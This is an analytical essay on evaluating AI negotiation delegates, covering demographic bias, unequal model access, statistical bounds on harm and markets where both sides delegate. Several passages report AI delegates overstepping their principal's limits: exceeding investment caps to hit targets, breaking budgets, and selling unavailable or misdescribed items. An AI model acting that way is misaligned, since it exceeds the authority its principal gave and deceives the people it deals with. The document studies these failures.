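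A delegate that copies an unambitious target preserves the gap, but overriding the target is risky too. Suppose Claire tells her delegate to settle for $11,500, while Mark tells his to hold out for $11,200. A delegate that ignored Claire's figure might save her $300, but it might also lose a car she would happily have bought for $11,500, a risk she didn't authorise. The delegate could instead tell her what similar buyers have paid, which she didn't know, and ask whether she wants to change her target.

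### What the model assumes about its principal

A model may also set different targets for users who make the same request. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) asked language models for salary negotiation advice, varying the description of the user. In one example, OpenAI's o3 suggested that a male medical specialist ask for $400,000 and a female one $280,000.

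The researchers found pronounced bias in salary advice beyond this one pair of answers. When they assigned the models different identities, scores on a standard knowledge test hardly changed. A developer who checked only for differences in accuracy could therefore miss the bias in salary advice. The researchers also note that assistants with a memory of past conversations may already have information about a user's gender, even if the user doesn't mention it when asking for help.

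A delegate can clear the floor and still ask for less because its principal is a woman. Suppose a woman would have accepted an employer's first offer of $260,000. Her delegate asks for $280,000 and gets $275,000, which is $15,000 more than she would have got alone. It may still have asked for $120,000 less than it would have for a man with the same job and instructions. She is better off, but the delegate has not represented her as well as it could have.

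Withholding the principal's name and gender from the delegate would remove the most obvious cues to gender and race, but it might not remove all of them, since people also mention their families, jobs and where they live. A price target based on market data is a useful second safeguard because it leaves the model less to estimate.

### What the counterpart knows about the principal

A delegate can reveal a good deal about its principal without naming them. In *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), a language model shopped for a consumer whom researchers had described to it in words. The seller's side could estimate from the conversation alone how much the consumer was willing to pay, and its estimate rose by about a dollar for each extra dollar in the consumer's limit. The researchers compared these delegates with others that were given only a numerical budget and told to keep it confidential.

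The experiment concerned willingness to pay in general, not race or gender. But Ayres and Siegelman found signs that car dealers used race and gender to guess what a customer would pay. A delegate that reveals details of its principal's life could help a dealer make the same guess, so the delegate should have only the information it needs for the purchase.

The counterpart may be an AI that treats people differently by gender or race. In a 2026 article, Khaki and Choi had copies of GPT-4 Turbo bargain as buyers and sellers, each with an assigned gender and one of four racial identities (white, Black, Asian or Latino). A buyer or seller that knew the other's gender and race made more profit than one that didn't. This advantage produces a gap between groups if some groups lose more from being identified, or if sellers usually know who the buyers are but not the reverse. Adding another persona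 to the buyer's instructions reduced the bias.

In an earlier audit, *What's in a Name?*, Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 and other models for advice in situations such as deciding on an opening offer to a named seller. The advice systematically disadvantaged people with names common among women and racial minorities, and Black women fared worst. Giving the model a relevant number, such as an estimate of what the item was worth, counteracted the bias, while adding other details had inconsistent effects. A buyer's delegate could therefore do well for its own principal while widening a gap by offering less to a Black seller, which a test that looks only at principals would miss.

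GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo date from 2023, and much more capable models have replaced them. The example with o3 suggests that bias in salary advice lasted until at least 2025, but it doesn't show how current models bargain. An evaluator would have to repeat these tests on the model the delegate uses.

Human counterparts may treat a delegate differently depending on the gender it seems to have. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it*, labelled AI partners as male or female. LMU's *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* (2025) reports that the more than 400 participants exploited the female-labelled AI and distrusted the male-labelled AI about as much as they did human partners with the same labels. They exploited the female-labelled AI even more often than they exploited women.

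Hill (2026), in *Female AI Agents Got Paid Less According To New Study*, describes a University of Limerick experiment in which female-presenting agents received 10.25% less pay than male-presenting ones for identical work. According to Euronews' *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026), the agents were colleagues in a virtual office, so the figure doesn't measure a loss in bargaining. Still, a company that gives its delegate a woman's name and voice could get worse terms for all its customers, including men, in addition to the penalty that Godazgar and colleagues found for the AI label.

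An AI delegate without a face may be less likely to reproduce gender and racial gaps. Hale, Schweitzer and Gratch note that giving a virtual agent a body can draw attention to stereotypes about race and gender, and that people sometimes work together better when they can't see each other. But leaving out a name and a face doesn't guarantee neutrality. Bazazi and colleagues point out that people often attribute a gender to systems such as ChatGPT anyway.

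Counterparts can also discriminate by not answering. In research on used cars, sellers who replied to gay men offered them the same discounts as other buyers. The difference was in whether sellers replied, Erika Kirgios says in Chicago Booth Review's *Do Gay Men Have a Tougher Time Buying Used Cars?* (2025). An evaluator who compares only completed conversations would find no gap in that market. Unanswered messages should therefore count as failed negotiations, as refusals to deal with an AI do.

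A delegate could reduce the harm from sellers not replying by contacting more of them, even if it can't change anyone's attitude. If half of the sellers ignore one principal and a quarter ignore another, the first has to contact 20 sellers to get ten replies, while the second has to contact only about 13. Writing to seven more sellers takes a person an evening but takes a delegate almost no time. This works only where there are enough similar cars for sale.

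### Unequal access to good models

Even if every delegate treated men and women identically, a gap could arise because some people have better delegates. In simulated negotiations between AI buyers and sellers, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*. Weaker selling agents lost up to 14% of their profit compared with negotiations between equally capable agents.

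How much of that becomes a gap between groups depends on who uses which model. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women pay for the better delegate. The average gap from this source alone is

(0.60 − 0.40) × 230 = 46,

or $46 a car. If both groups were equally likely to have the better delegate, the gap would be zero, although individuals with the weaker one would still pay more. The simulations show that weaker models cost their users money, but they don't show which groups have them.

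Some Project Deal runs also mixed stronger and weaker Claude models, and in those runs the choice of model mattered more than requests for tough bargaining. Imas and colleagues, by contrast, report that better models made little difference to their results. The two findings may be compatible, because a stronger model gives its user an advantage over someone with a weaker one. If everybody upgrades, the buyers' and sellers' improvements may largely cancel out, while the differences due to people's instructions would remain.

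Giving everyone a free upgrade to a better model would therefore close only the part of the gap that comes from the model. Someone who doesn't know what to ask for would still need help instructing the delegate, which could include a good interview by the delegate before it starts bargaining.

### When only the opponent has AI help

AI can also affect people who don't use it. In two experiments at York University in Toronto, Bahmani (2026) told some negotiators that their opponent had used AI for training or assistance (*Examining the Role of Gender in Reactions to AI-Augmentation in Negotiation*). Bahmani reasoned that this could make the opponent seem better prepared, whether or not the AI had helped.

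In the first experiment, people negotiated with each other in a laboratory. In the second, a larger online sample negotiated with standardised AI programs that they believed were human. Women tended to get worse results when they knew their opponent had AI help, while men's results stayed about the same, with some signs of improvement.

This evidence is weak. The results only partly supported the prediction that men and women would react differently to an opponent's use of AI, and neither gender nor knowing about the AI had a clear effect by itself. Bahmani expected women to do worse because they feared confirming a stereotype about women as negotiators, and men to react to a threat to their masculinity, but the data supported neither explanation. The opponents in these experiments also used AI only as an aid, and people may react differently to an opponent who hands the whole negotiation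 to AI.

If the pattern is real, though, it would lower women's floors. Suppose Claire, bargaining alone, pays $11,600 when the seller has no AI and $11,700 when she knows the seller has AI help. A delegate that pays $11,650 fails for her in the first case and passes in the second. Mark pays $11,200 alone in both cases, so the gap between them grows from $400 to $500 even though neither has used a delegate. An evaluator who tracks only the delegate's gain for Claire would see an improvement.

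### Reporting the gap as well as the gains

No experiment seems to have compared what Black and white principals gain from AI delegates, and the evidence on gender comes mostly from agents bargaining with other agents. Evaluators will have to measure the effect for each delegate by comparing each group's average result with and without it.

| Average surplus | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
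| Without the delegate | $700 | $600 | $100 |
| With the delegate | $900 | $650 | $250 |
| Change | +$200 | +$50 | +$150 |

The delegate passes for both groups, and its average gain of $125 looks good. But the gap has more than doubled. It always changes by the difference between the two groups' gains, here

200 − 50 = 150.

Reporting only the gap would be misleading too. If the delegate left women's surplus at $600 and reduced men's from $700 to $600, it would close the gap without helping anybody, and men would fall below the floor of what they would have won alone. The report should give each group's gain next to the gap.

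The evaluator also has to decide in advance whether to measure the gap in dollars or as a percentage. Suppose the delegate raises men's average from $700 to $900 and women's from $600 to $780. Women gain 30% and men about 29%, so the gap shrinks slightly in relative terms but grows from $100 to $120. Dollars are better for a single purchase because they measure what people can spend, but percentages make it easier to compare gaps across cars, furniture and salaries.

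Detecting a change of 0.05 in the gap takes more than the 392 people per arm needed to detect an average gain of that size. If half of the participants are women, it takes four times as many, or 1,568. For a racial group that makes up 10% of the sample, the multiplier is

1 ÷ 0.10 + 1 ÷ 0.90 = 11.1,

and each arm needs about 4,360 people. Recruiting equal numbers from the two groups brings this back to 1,568. Black women need a group of their own in such a trial, because dealers in the Chicago audits treated them differently from both white women and Black men.

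A company could run a small trial, find no significant change in the gap, and present that as proof of fairness. A non-inferiority margin would prevent this by requiring the trial to rule out a widening of more than a set amount, such as $50.

If the gap remains or widens, further trials can show where it comes from. Each changes one thing and keeps the rest the same.

| What the evaluator changes | What a smaller gap would point to |
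|---|---|
| Gives every delegate the same instructions | Differences in what principals ask for |
| Removes the principal's name, gender and race from what the delegate sees | The model's assumptions about its principal |
| Hides the principal's identity from counterparts | How counterparts treat different groups |
| Gives everyone the same model | Unequal access to good delegates |

The reductions may not add up to the whole gap, because the causes can affect each other. For example, a stronger model might make up for vague instructions, so giving everyone the same instructions would narrow the gap less once they all had that model. The evaluator can test for such interactions by changing two causes at once.

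## Average gains and harm to individuals

A delegate can raise the average result for men, for women and for principals as a whole while many individuals lose. Suppose it gains $100 each for 90 of 100 principals and costs the other ten $500 each. The average change is

(90 × 100 − 10 × 500) ÷ 100 = 40,

the same as if everyone had gained $40. *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (2026) makes the point generally: if nothing limits how large a result can be, an average doesn't show whether a few people benefited or nearly everyone did.

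An average effect of zero doesn't rule out harm to individuals either. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) imagines a website with two versions, each of which gets clicks from half of the users who see it. Switching versions might affect nobody, or it might make half of the users start clicking and the other half stop.

The share harmed is the fraction of principals who do worse with the delegate than they would have alone. Even a perfect trial can't measure it, because each person is in only one arm. With millions of participants, an evaluator would know exactly how unaided and delegates' results are each distributed, but not which unaided result belongs with which delegate's result. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, describe this as an intrinsic limit on what large randomized experiments can show about individuals. A trial can still rule out some values of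 the share harmed.

### Why the answer is anywhere from 0 to 30%

Suppose an evaluator defines a good deal in advance, and 60% of unaided people and 70% of delegates reach one. Every principal belongs to one of four groups.

| Alone | With the delegate | Share of principals |
|---|---|---|
| Good deal | Good deal | a |
| Good deal | No good deal | h (harmed) |
| No good deal | Good deal | b (helped) |
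| No good deal | No good deal | n |

In the unaided arm, a + h = 0.60, and in the arm with delegates, a + b = 0.70. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives b − h = 0.10. The share of people the delegate helps is therefore 10 percentage points larger than the share it harms, but this difference doesn't determine either share.

At the lower end, h = 0, which gives a = 0.60, b = 0.10 and n = 0.30. These shares add up to 1 and fit both arms, so the delegate may have harmed nobody.

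The harmed share, h, can't exceed 0.30, because everyone in the harmed group misses a good deal with the delegate and only 30% of principals do. It can reach 0.30 if a = 0.30, b = 0.40 and n = 0. Then 30% of principals miss a good deal they would have won alone, and 40% get one they would not have won alone.

Writing p₀ for the success rate alone and p₁ for the rate with the delegate, the general rule is

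max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

Statisticians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. They are sharp, meaning that every value between them fits the data, so a larger trial wouldn't narrow them. Kallus proves that a trial can determine the exact share only in degenerate cases, such as when nobody gets a good deal alone, so the delegate can't take one away.

The uncertainty can decide whether the delegate is worth using. Suppose an evaluator thinks that costing someone a good deal is twice as bad as winning one for someone else is good. The delegate's value is then

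b − 2h = (h + 0.10) − 2h = 0.10 − h,

which is positive only if the delegate harms fewer than 10% of principals. The trial can't tell whether it does.

### Bounds for results in dollars

Surplus can take any value, not just good or bad. For this case, Kallus gives bounds that compare the two arms at every possible level of surplus, y:

- The share harmed is at least the largest value of P(Y(1) < y) − P(Y(0) ≤ y).
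- It is at most 1 minus the largest value of P(Y(0) ≤ y) − P(Y(1) < y).

Here P(Y(1) < y) is the fraction of delegates' results below y, and P(Y(0) ≤ y) is the fraction of unaided results at or below y.

Suppose that buyers average $600 in surplus on their own and $700 with delegates, and that both sets of results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $500. The share of buyers harmed by using a delegate is then between zero and 92%. The upper bound comes from the share of results below each surplus level. The two groups differ most at $650, where 54% of unaided results and 46% of delegates' results fall below. Subtracting that gap of 8 percentage points from 100% gives 92%.

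At that extreme, 92% of principals would lose a trivial amount and the other 8% would gain about $1,250 each. An evaluator who doesn't care about trivial losses can count only people who lose more than, say, $200, but this lowers the maximum only to about 76%.

A further assumption, rank invariance, can settle the matter. It means that the person who would have done best alone also does best with the delegate, the second-best stays second, and so on. In this example everyone would then gain exactly $100. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) bounds the share of borrowers who would pay more under a mandatory repayment structure, then adds rank invariance and concludes that around 90% would benefit on one measure. Rank invariance is hard to defend for delegates, because good hagglers may write poor instructions.

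### What personal characteristics add

Kallus narrows the range by computing the bounds separately for different kinds of people, such as experienced and inexperienced negotiators, and averaging them.

| | Good deal alone | Good deal with the delegate | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 90% | 75% | 15% to 25% |
| Inexperienced | 30% | 65% | 0% to 30% |
| Everyone | 60% | 70% | 7.5% to 27.5% |

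The overall success rates are still 60% and 70%, but the lower bound on the share of principals harmed has risen from zero to 7.5%, so the delegate must have harmed some of them. If only inexperienced principals used it, between 0% and 15% of all principals would be harmed, so harm would be possible but no longer certain.

The more precisely characteristics predict results, the narrower the range of possible harm rates. In one of Kallus's simulations, the range shrank from 0–50% to a single value of 25%. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows that four well-chosen groups can give the sharp bounds, so finer groups aren't always necessary.

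Kallus reanalysed an experiment that compared three kinds of support for unemployed people in France: standard benefits, public job counselling and private job counselling. Moving people from private to public counselling slightly increased the average chance of finding work within six months. When the analysis ignored personal characteristics, the lower bound on the share of people harmed was zero. Including them raised the bound above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so the change must have kept some people from finding work in that time. However, the characteristics predicted results rather poorly, and the range of possible values for the share harmed stayed wide.

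The method doesn't identify the people harmed. Kallus suggests starting with the groups whose average falls, which here would be the experienced negotiators.

### What repeated negotiations can and cannot show

If someone negotiates often, their results with a delegate can be compared with their results without it. Suppose a purchasing manager makes 400 similar purchases and tosses a coin before each to decide whether to send the delegate or negotiate herself. The results show whether she does better with the delegate on average. If many managers did the same, an evaluator could estimate how many of them do worse with the delegate in the long run, which isn't possible with only one purchase per manager.

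But she still makes each purchase only once. If she gets a good deal in 60% of purchases alone and 70% with the delegate, the same arithmetic as before shows that in anywhere from 0 to 30% of purchases, using the delegate may have made her miss a good deal she would have got alone.

Chance raises a further question, because the same manager might succeed or fail with the same seller on the same day. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, analyse results that stay partly random even when all their causes are fixed. If nothing hidden varied between her purchases, their approach would treat the two results as independent, and the share of purchases harmed would be

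0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18.

Some unobserved factor usually does vary. A generous seller makes both the manager and the delegate more likely to succeed, which lowers the share harmed, but a seller who likes people and dislikes software raises it. Watson and Beckers show that allowing for chance does not by itself narrow the bounds, so the share harmed could again be anywhere from 0 to 30%.

Assumptions about chance can narrow the range. Suppose that, whatever the seller is like, the manager and the delegate each have at least a 10% chance of success and at least a 10% chance of failure. Watson and Beckers' method then gives a range of 8% to 24% for her randomized purchases. Data can sometimes contradict such an assumption but can't prove it, so the evaluator has to argue for the 10% minimum.

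### Rare large losses

The share harmed counts a $1 loss the same as a $10,000 loss. *The Automated but Risky Game* looked for serious losses by testing nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all from 2025 or earlier. The researchers collected 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property, and used 50 in the main tests. Each model acted as buyer and as seller against every model, including itself. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. The researchers told buyers to reject any price over budget and sellers to reject any price below cost.

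| Model | Broke the budget as buyer | Sold below cost as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

No model exceeded a budget that was at or above the retail price. At the lowest budget, no deal was acceptable to both sides, so the violation rates are probably higher than ordinary shoppers would have seen. But a single violation could be expensive. Stanford HAI describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, but whose agent agreed to $900. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, said he would not trust an AI to negotiate his next car purchase and advised people to use agents only to search for information.

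Generous budgets also led some buyers to pay more than the retail price, often because the seller had asked for their budget and then used it as a starting point. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided this, but the other four models overpaid at least sometimes. Even when they didn't overpay, buyers with large budgets settled sooner. Average discounts varied by nearly nine percentage points across budgets.

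Buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more when they faced stronger ones, which could also be a large sum. The figure comes from 39 negotiations that every pairing of agents completed. These included property, so the average price was about $1.4 million, and 2% of that was roughly $30,000. Sellers with weaker agents got prices up to 14% lower, which would mean a larger percentage fall in their profit.

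Much more capable models have since replaced these, and tests from 2026 suggest that the best ones rarely break a clearly stated limit. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, the strongest models never accepted a contract that lost money for their side, and the middle tier accepted one in 0.6% of cases. The weakest tier accepted one in 19.2% of cases, mostly because of two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B.

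*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,800 simulated price negotiations each and counted critical violations, such as breaking the model's own reservation price or making an invalid move. Seven models had none, and the worst model had them in 2.06% of its negotiations.

GPT-4o-mini was among the seven with none, although it accepted money-losing contracts in 36% of Liang and Xu's negotiations. The results probably differ because Zhang and colleagues gave the model its limit as a number, while Liang and Xu's buyers had to work out expected revenue from uncertain demand. When Zhang and colleagues added resale values and costs in a separate test, about a third of the model's deals lost money too. A delegate that stays within a price ceiling may therefore still accept an unprofitable deal.

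A delegate may also exceed its limits to reach a goal. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) had eight models manage investments under a cap on their holdings of a risky asset. None exceeded the cap when users asked them to, but when they were only given a target return, two models exceeded it in over 90% of the cases in which they acted, and two more did so in over 30%. The study tested investing rather than bargaining, but a delegate told to secure a deal within a spending limit faces a similar conflict. A delegate that exceeds the limit oversteps the authority its principal gave it, even if its average result is good.

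Price records don't show some of the worst losses. In 15.4% of their agreed sales, sellers tested in *BazaarBench* under ordinary instructions completed the sale even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than they had stated. If a buyer's delegate pays $200 for a $300 phone that the seller never had, the price looks good but the buyer has lost $200.

Trials of ordinary size can easily miss rare large losses. If a delegate has no large loss in n independent negotiations, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the true rate of such losses is below about 3 ÷ n. That limit is 0.75% for 400 negotiations and about 0.17% for 1,800.

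### Four rules for passing

An evaluator could pass a delegate if it meets one of these rules:

- The average change is positive.
- The delegate harms at most 20% of principals.
- The worst-affected 5% lose no more than $500 on average.
- The company can refund every loss, including the fee, by charging everyone else an equal fee, without leaving anybody worse off than they would have been alone.

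Suppose that 100 principals try each of four delegates, and that we can see what each principal would have won alone.

| Delegate | Changes among 100 principals | Average change | Share harmed | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 gain $100, 30 lose $50 | +$55 | 30% | −$50 |
| B | 98 gain $100, 2 lose $3,000 | +$38 | 2% | −$1,140 |
| C | 90 gain $10, 10 lose $100 | −$1 | 10% | −$100 |
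| D | 5 gain $2,000, 75 gain $10, 20 lose $100 | +$87.50 | 20% | −$100 |

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive average | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| At most 20% harmed | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Limit on the worst losses | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Refund guarantee | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The cap on the share of people harmed rules out delegate A, which causes many small losses, but allows B, which costs two people $3,000 each. The limit on the worst losses does the opposite.

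The refund guarantee is a form of insurance. For delegate B, refunds cost $6,000, so the other 98 principals pay about $61 each and keep $39 of their gain. For delegate D, refunds cost $2,000, or $25 for each of the other 80, most of whom gained only $10. Charging a percentage of each person's gain would solve this, but the company would have to know what each person gained.

In practice nobody sees these individual changes. A trial can estimate the average change directly, but it can only put bounds on the share of principals harmed. If those bounds are 7.5% and 27.5%, a delegate fails a 5% cap and passes a 30% cap, but the trial can't settle whether it meets a 20% cap. The average loss of the worst-affected 5% also depends on each principal's results with and without the delegate, which are never observed together.

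An evaluator can avoid this problem by limiting bad results rather than losses relative to what the principal would have achieved alone. For example, the evaluator can check whether a buyer paid more than her reservation price without knowing what she would have paid alone. The rule could allow at most one deal in 1,000 to break the principal's limit. Showing that a delegate meets this standard would take about 3,000 negotiations without a violation.

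A refund guarantee has the same problem. If a principal claims that she would have paid $300 less on her own, neither she nor the company can prove whether that's true. Refunds based on an estimated personal floor would compensate people for bad luck and reward those who exaggerate their skill. Refunds for deals that break the principal's stated limit are much easier to administer.

Even then, people can dispute what the limit was. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit during the negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The company's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process. The paper suggests having the agent ask for confirmation before it commits, or adding a cooling-off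 period in which the principal can still object.

### Frequent and rare negotiations

The argument for judging by averages is that a principal who delegates often will gain close to the average amount per negotiation. Suppose a company uses delegate B for 2,500 purchases. It can expect to gain about $95,000. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about $22,000, so an overall loss is very unlikely. Rejecting the delegate because of its occasional $3,000 losses would cost the company money.

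If each purchase carries a 2% chance of a $3,000 loss, someone who makes 20 purchases has a 33% chance of at least one such loss, and one is enough to leave her worse off overall. Someone who buys a single house faces that 2% chance only once, but has no later purchases to make up the loss. A poor salary deal can be worse because the shortfall recurs every year, so losing $5,000 a year for five years adds up to $25,000.

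Even frequent users can't always rely on the population's average gain. Over many negotiations, a strong negotiator's results will approach her own average, which may be a loss even if the population's is a gain. Losses may also be correlated. If suppliers discover that a company's delegate reveals its budget when asked, they can exploit this in every contract, and the calculation for 2,500 independent purchases no longer holds.

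Users also need to stay solvent long enough to benefit from a good average. Zhang and colleagues ran negotiations in sequence, with each model paying running costs from a limited cash balance. The five strongest models never went bankrupt, but GPT-4o-mini did in half of its sessions, as small mistakes accumulated.

Protecting every negotiation also has drawbacks, because people make expensive mistakes without delegates too. If 3% of buyers would overpay by $3,000 without a delegate and 2% do with one, banning the delegate because of its large losses would make such losses more common. The evaluator should therefore compare how often very bad results occur with and without delegates. A large enough trial can show this, but it can't show whether the same people would have very bad results in both cases.

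For routine purchases, a positive average gain is a reasonable rule if the evaluator also checks that losses don't cluster. For negotiations over a house or a salary, the delegate should also produce very bad results no more often than people do alone, and the principal should approve the final terms. Approval takes a house buyer a few minutes, but a company that had to approve thousands of small supplier contracts would lose much of the benefit of delegating.

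## When both sides use AI delegates

The comparisons so far vary only whether one principal has a delegate. Once delegates become common, "without the delegate" could mean that Ana alone goes without one while sellers and other buyers keep theirs, or that nobody has one. The same delegate can pass against the first baseline and fail against the second.

### Splitting $1,000

Suppose two equally skilled people, Ben and Carla, have to split $1,000. A delegate costs $30 and wins its principal an extra $100 from someone who bargains alone. If both use delegates, they split the money as they would have without them.

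| | Carla bargains alone | Carla delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Ben bargains alone | Ben $500, Carla $500 | Ben $400, Carla $570 |
| Ben delegates | Ben $570, Carla $400 | Ben $470, Carla $470 |

If Carla bargains alone, Ben gets $570 by delegating and $500 otherwise. If she delegates, he gets $470 by delegating and $400 otherwise. Delegating is $70 better for him in both cases, and the same is true for her. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both delegate and get $470 each, although each would get $500 if neither delegated.

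The two baselines give opposite verdicts on Ben's delegate:

- If he alone went without one, he would get $400, so it passes by $70.
- If nobody had one, he would get $500, so it fails by $30.

Ben controls only his own choice, so he should decide whether to keep his delegate based on the $70. The $30 loss matters to someone who can set the rules for both of them, such as a marketplace or a regulator.

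The loss can occur even when each delegate faithfully pushes as hard as it can for its own principal, because it comes from both sides using delegates. Ben's delegate could also secretly give away $60 of his money and still pass the first baseline.

The loss here is only the fee, so it could be small if delegates are cheap. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on AI agents in markets, expect prices to be low because software costs almost nothing to copy. But they add that prices could rise with the stakes if a delegate bargains better when it has more computing power. Suppose that spending x dollars on computing wins 20√x dollars from the other side. Each person gains from spending more until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar:

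10 ÷ √x = 1, so x = 100.

Ben and Carla each spend $100 on a delegate. The delegates' efforts cancel out, and each person ends up with $400. Either of them would get $300 by going without a delegate while the other kept theirs, and each would get $500 if neither used one. The delegates therefore beat the first baseline by $100 and fall short of the second by $100.

### When both people gain

Delegates can also create value. A buyer who doesn't mind waiting might accept a later delivery date for a lower price, and two delegates given their principals' priorities may find such a trade when the people would have missed it. If the delegates raise the total from $1,000 to $1,100, Ben and Carla each get $550, or $520 after the $30 fee. If the total stays at $1,000 but each delegate saves its principal time worth $40, the time saved is worth more than the fee.

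| | Result for each when both delegate | Compared with going without alone | Compared with nobody having one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates only shift money | $470 | +$70 | −$30 |
| Delegates find better trades | $520 | +$120 | +$20 |
| Delegates save time | $510 | +$110 | +$10 |

Both people gain if the better trades are worth more than the two fees together, or if the time saved is worth more to each person than one fee. If the delegates differ in quality, as with the mixed Claude models in Project Deal, one person could end up better off and the other worse off than if neither had a delegate.

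People without delegates can also benefit when others use them, as some may have done in the chip-trading games run by Zhu and colleagues. In that case, a principal who negotiates alone does better when others delegate than when nobody does, so the first outcome is the harder baseline for a delegate to beat.

### Lawyers in pay disputes

Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013), in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, tested for this pattern among human delegates in pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their police and fire workers from 1978 to 1995. Each side submitted a final offer, and an arbitrator had to pick one of the two. The table shows how often the employer won in 814 cases.

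| | Union without a lawyer | Union with a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Employer without a lawyer | 41% | 19% |
| Employer with a lawyer | 71% | 45% |

Each side won much more often with a lawyer, whether or not the other side had one. But employers won about as often when both sides had lawyers as when neither did. After adjusting for the offers and the year, Ashenfelter and colleagues found that a lawyer raised either side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points.

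For each side, hiring a lawyer was probably worth much more than it cost. A union's lawyer raised the pay increase that arbitrators favoured by an estimated 2.1 percentage points, and an employer's lawyer lowered it by an estimated 2.5. A permanent increase of one point was worth $2,000 to $3,000 per officer, so a shift of two points was worth at least $40,000 for a force of ten. Legal fees came to about $5,000 for a union and up to $15,000 for an employer.

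Lawyers gradually became the norm. Both sides had one in 30% of cases in 1978 and in 67% between 1990 and 1995. Employers were slower than unions to hire them, perhaps because employers took time to learn how much worse they would do without one.

Lawyers may also have made their clients more realistic at first. Between 1978 and 1983, employers with lawyers made offers about 0.6 percentage points closer to the union's, but this effect later disappeared. An early trial of AI delegates could likewise find a benefit that doesn't last.

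Lawyers were not assigned at random, so they may have gone to the sides with stronger cases. Only 61 cases had no lawyers at all, so the comparison between 41% and 45% is imprecise. The employer's true win rate with two lawyers could plausibly have been anywhere from 9 points lower to 17 points higher than with none. Each dispute was also over a single number, which left little room for the better trades that could make two delegates worthwhile. Ashenfelter and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers could enlarge the surplus when the sides bargain over several issues.

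In a study of court-ordered arbitration in Pittsburgh by Adler and colleagues, plaintiffs won 60% of what they claimed when neither side had a lawyer, 24% when only the defendant had one and 65% when both did. If the plaintiff's lawyer takes a third of that 65%, the plaintiff keeps about 43% of the claim. The lawyer then passes the first baseline, the plaintiff alone against a defendant with a lawyer, by 19 points, but fails the second, in which neither side has a lawyer, by 17.

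The Pittsburgh case differs slightly from Ben and Carla's because only the defendant had a reason to hire a lawyer first. With no lawyers, the plaintiff won 60% of the claim. If only the plaintiff hired one, the award rose to 82%, but the plaintiff kept just 55% after the fee. If only the defendant hired one, the award fell to 24%, and the plaintiff then needed a lawyer too.

Some unions and employers avoid the problem by agreeing to settle certain grievances through "expedited arbitration", which usually bars lawyers. Such agreements are easier to keep when the same two sides will meet again. Ana and a stranger selling her a car have little reason to trust each other's promise not to use a delegate.

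### Patience and crowded inboxes

Shahidi and colleagues argue that adopting AI agents can be rational for each person and still leave the market as a whole worse off than it could be. Their chapter is mainly theoretical, and they call the overall effect on welfare an empirical question.

One of their arguments concerns patience. Classic bargaining models assume that people want to finish quickly because their time is scarce. A delegate can start months earlier, run many negotiations at once and keep going for longer. In Ariel Rubinstein's well-known model, where the two sides take turns making offers in quick succession, one side's share of the money is

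other side's impatience ÷ (own impatience + other side's impatience),

where impatience is the rate at which a deal loses value for that side as time passes. If Ben and Carla both have an impatience of 3, they get half each. If a delegate lowers Ben's to 2, his share becomes 3 ÷ (2 + 3), or $600 of the $1,000. If Carla's delegate does the same for her, they are back to half each, minus two fees.

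Other benefits wouldn't cancel out in this way. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to search more widely and to avoid contracts that profit from people's mistakes, such as a phone plan that doesn't suit how much the customer calls. But firms may respond by making their prices harder to compare, and agents may cause congestion. For example, if everyone can send a customised job application with almost no effort, employers get so many that the right candidate is harder to find.

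*The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* (Imas and Krishnan, 2026) simulates this kind of congestion in a marketplace where customers look for contractors. In a small version of the market, AI improved the matches by extracting customers' preferences from their written descriptions. But when every customer had an agent that could message contractors, requests rose fivefold, the share that got a reply fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%.

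If contractors had kept sending the same number of replies, five times as many requests would have cut the reply rate only to about 10%. It fell to 2%, which means they sent about a fifth as many replies as before. The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on how the simulated contractors handle overload, and real contractors might cope better.

Suppose a customer writes to 10 contractors by hand, while an agent writes to 50. At the simulation's reply rates, the customer would have got about five replies before agents spread. In the crowded market, the agent gets one reply on average and the customer writing by hand gets 0.2. The agent gets five times as many replies as the customer without one, but only a fifth as many as customers used to get by hand. Contacting more sellers can help a principal whom many sellers ignore, but it works much less well if every delegate does it.

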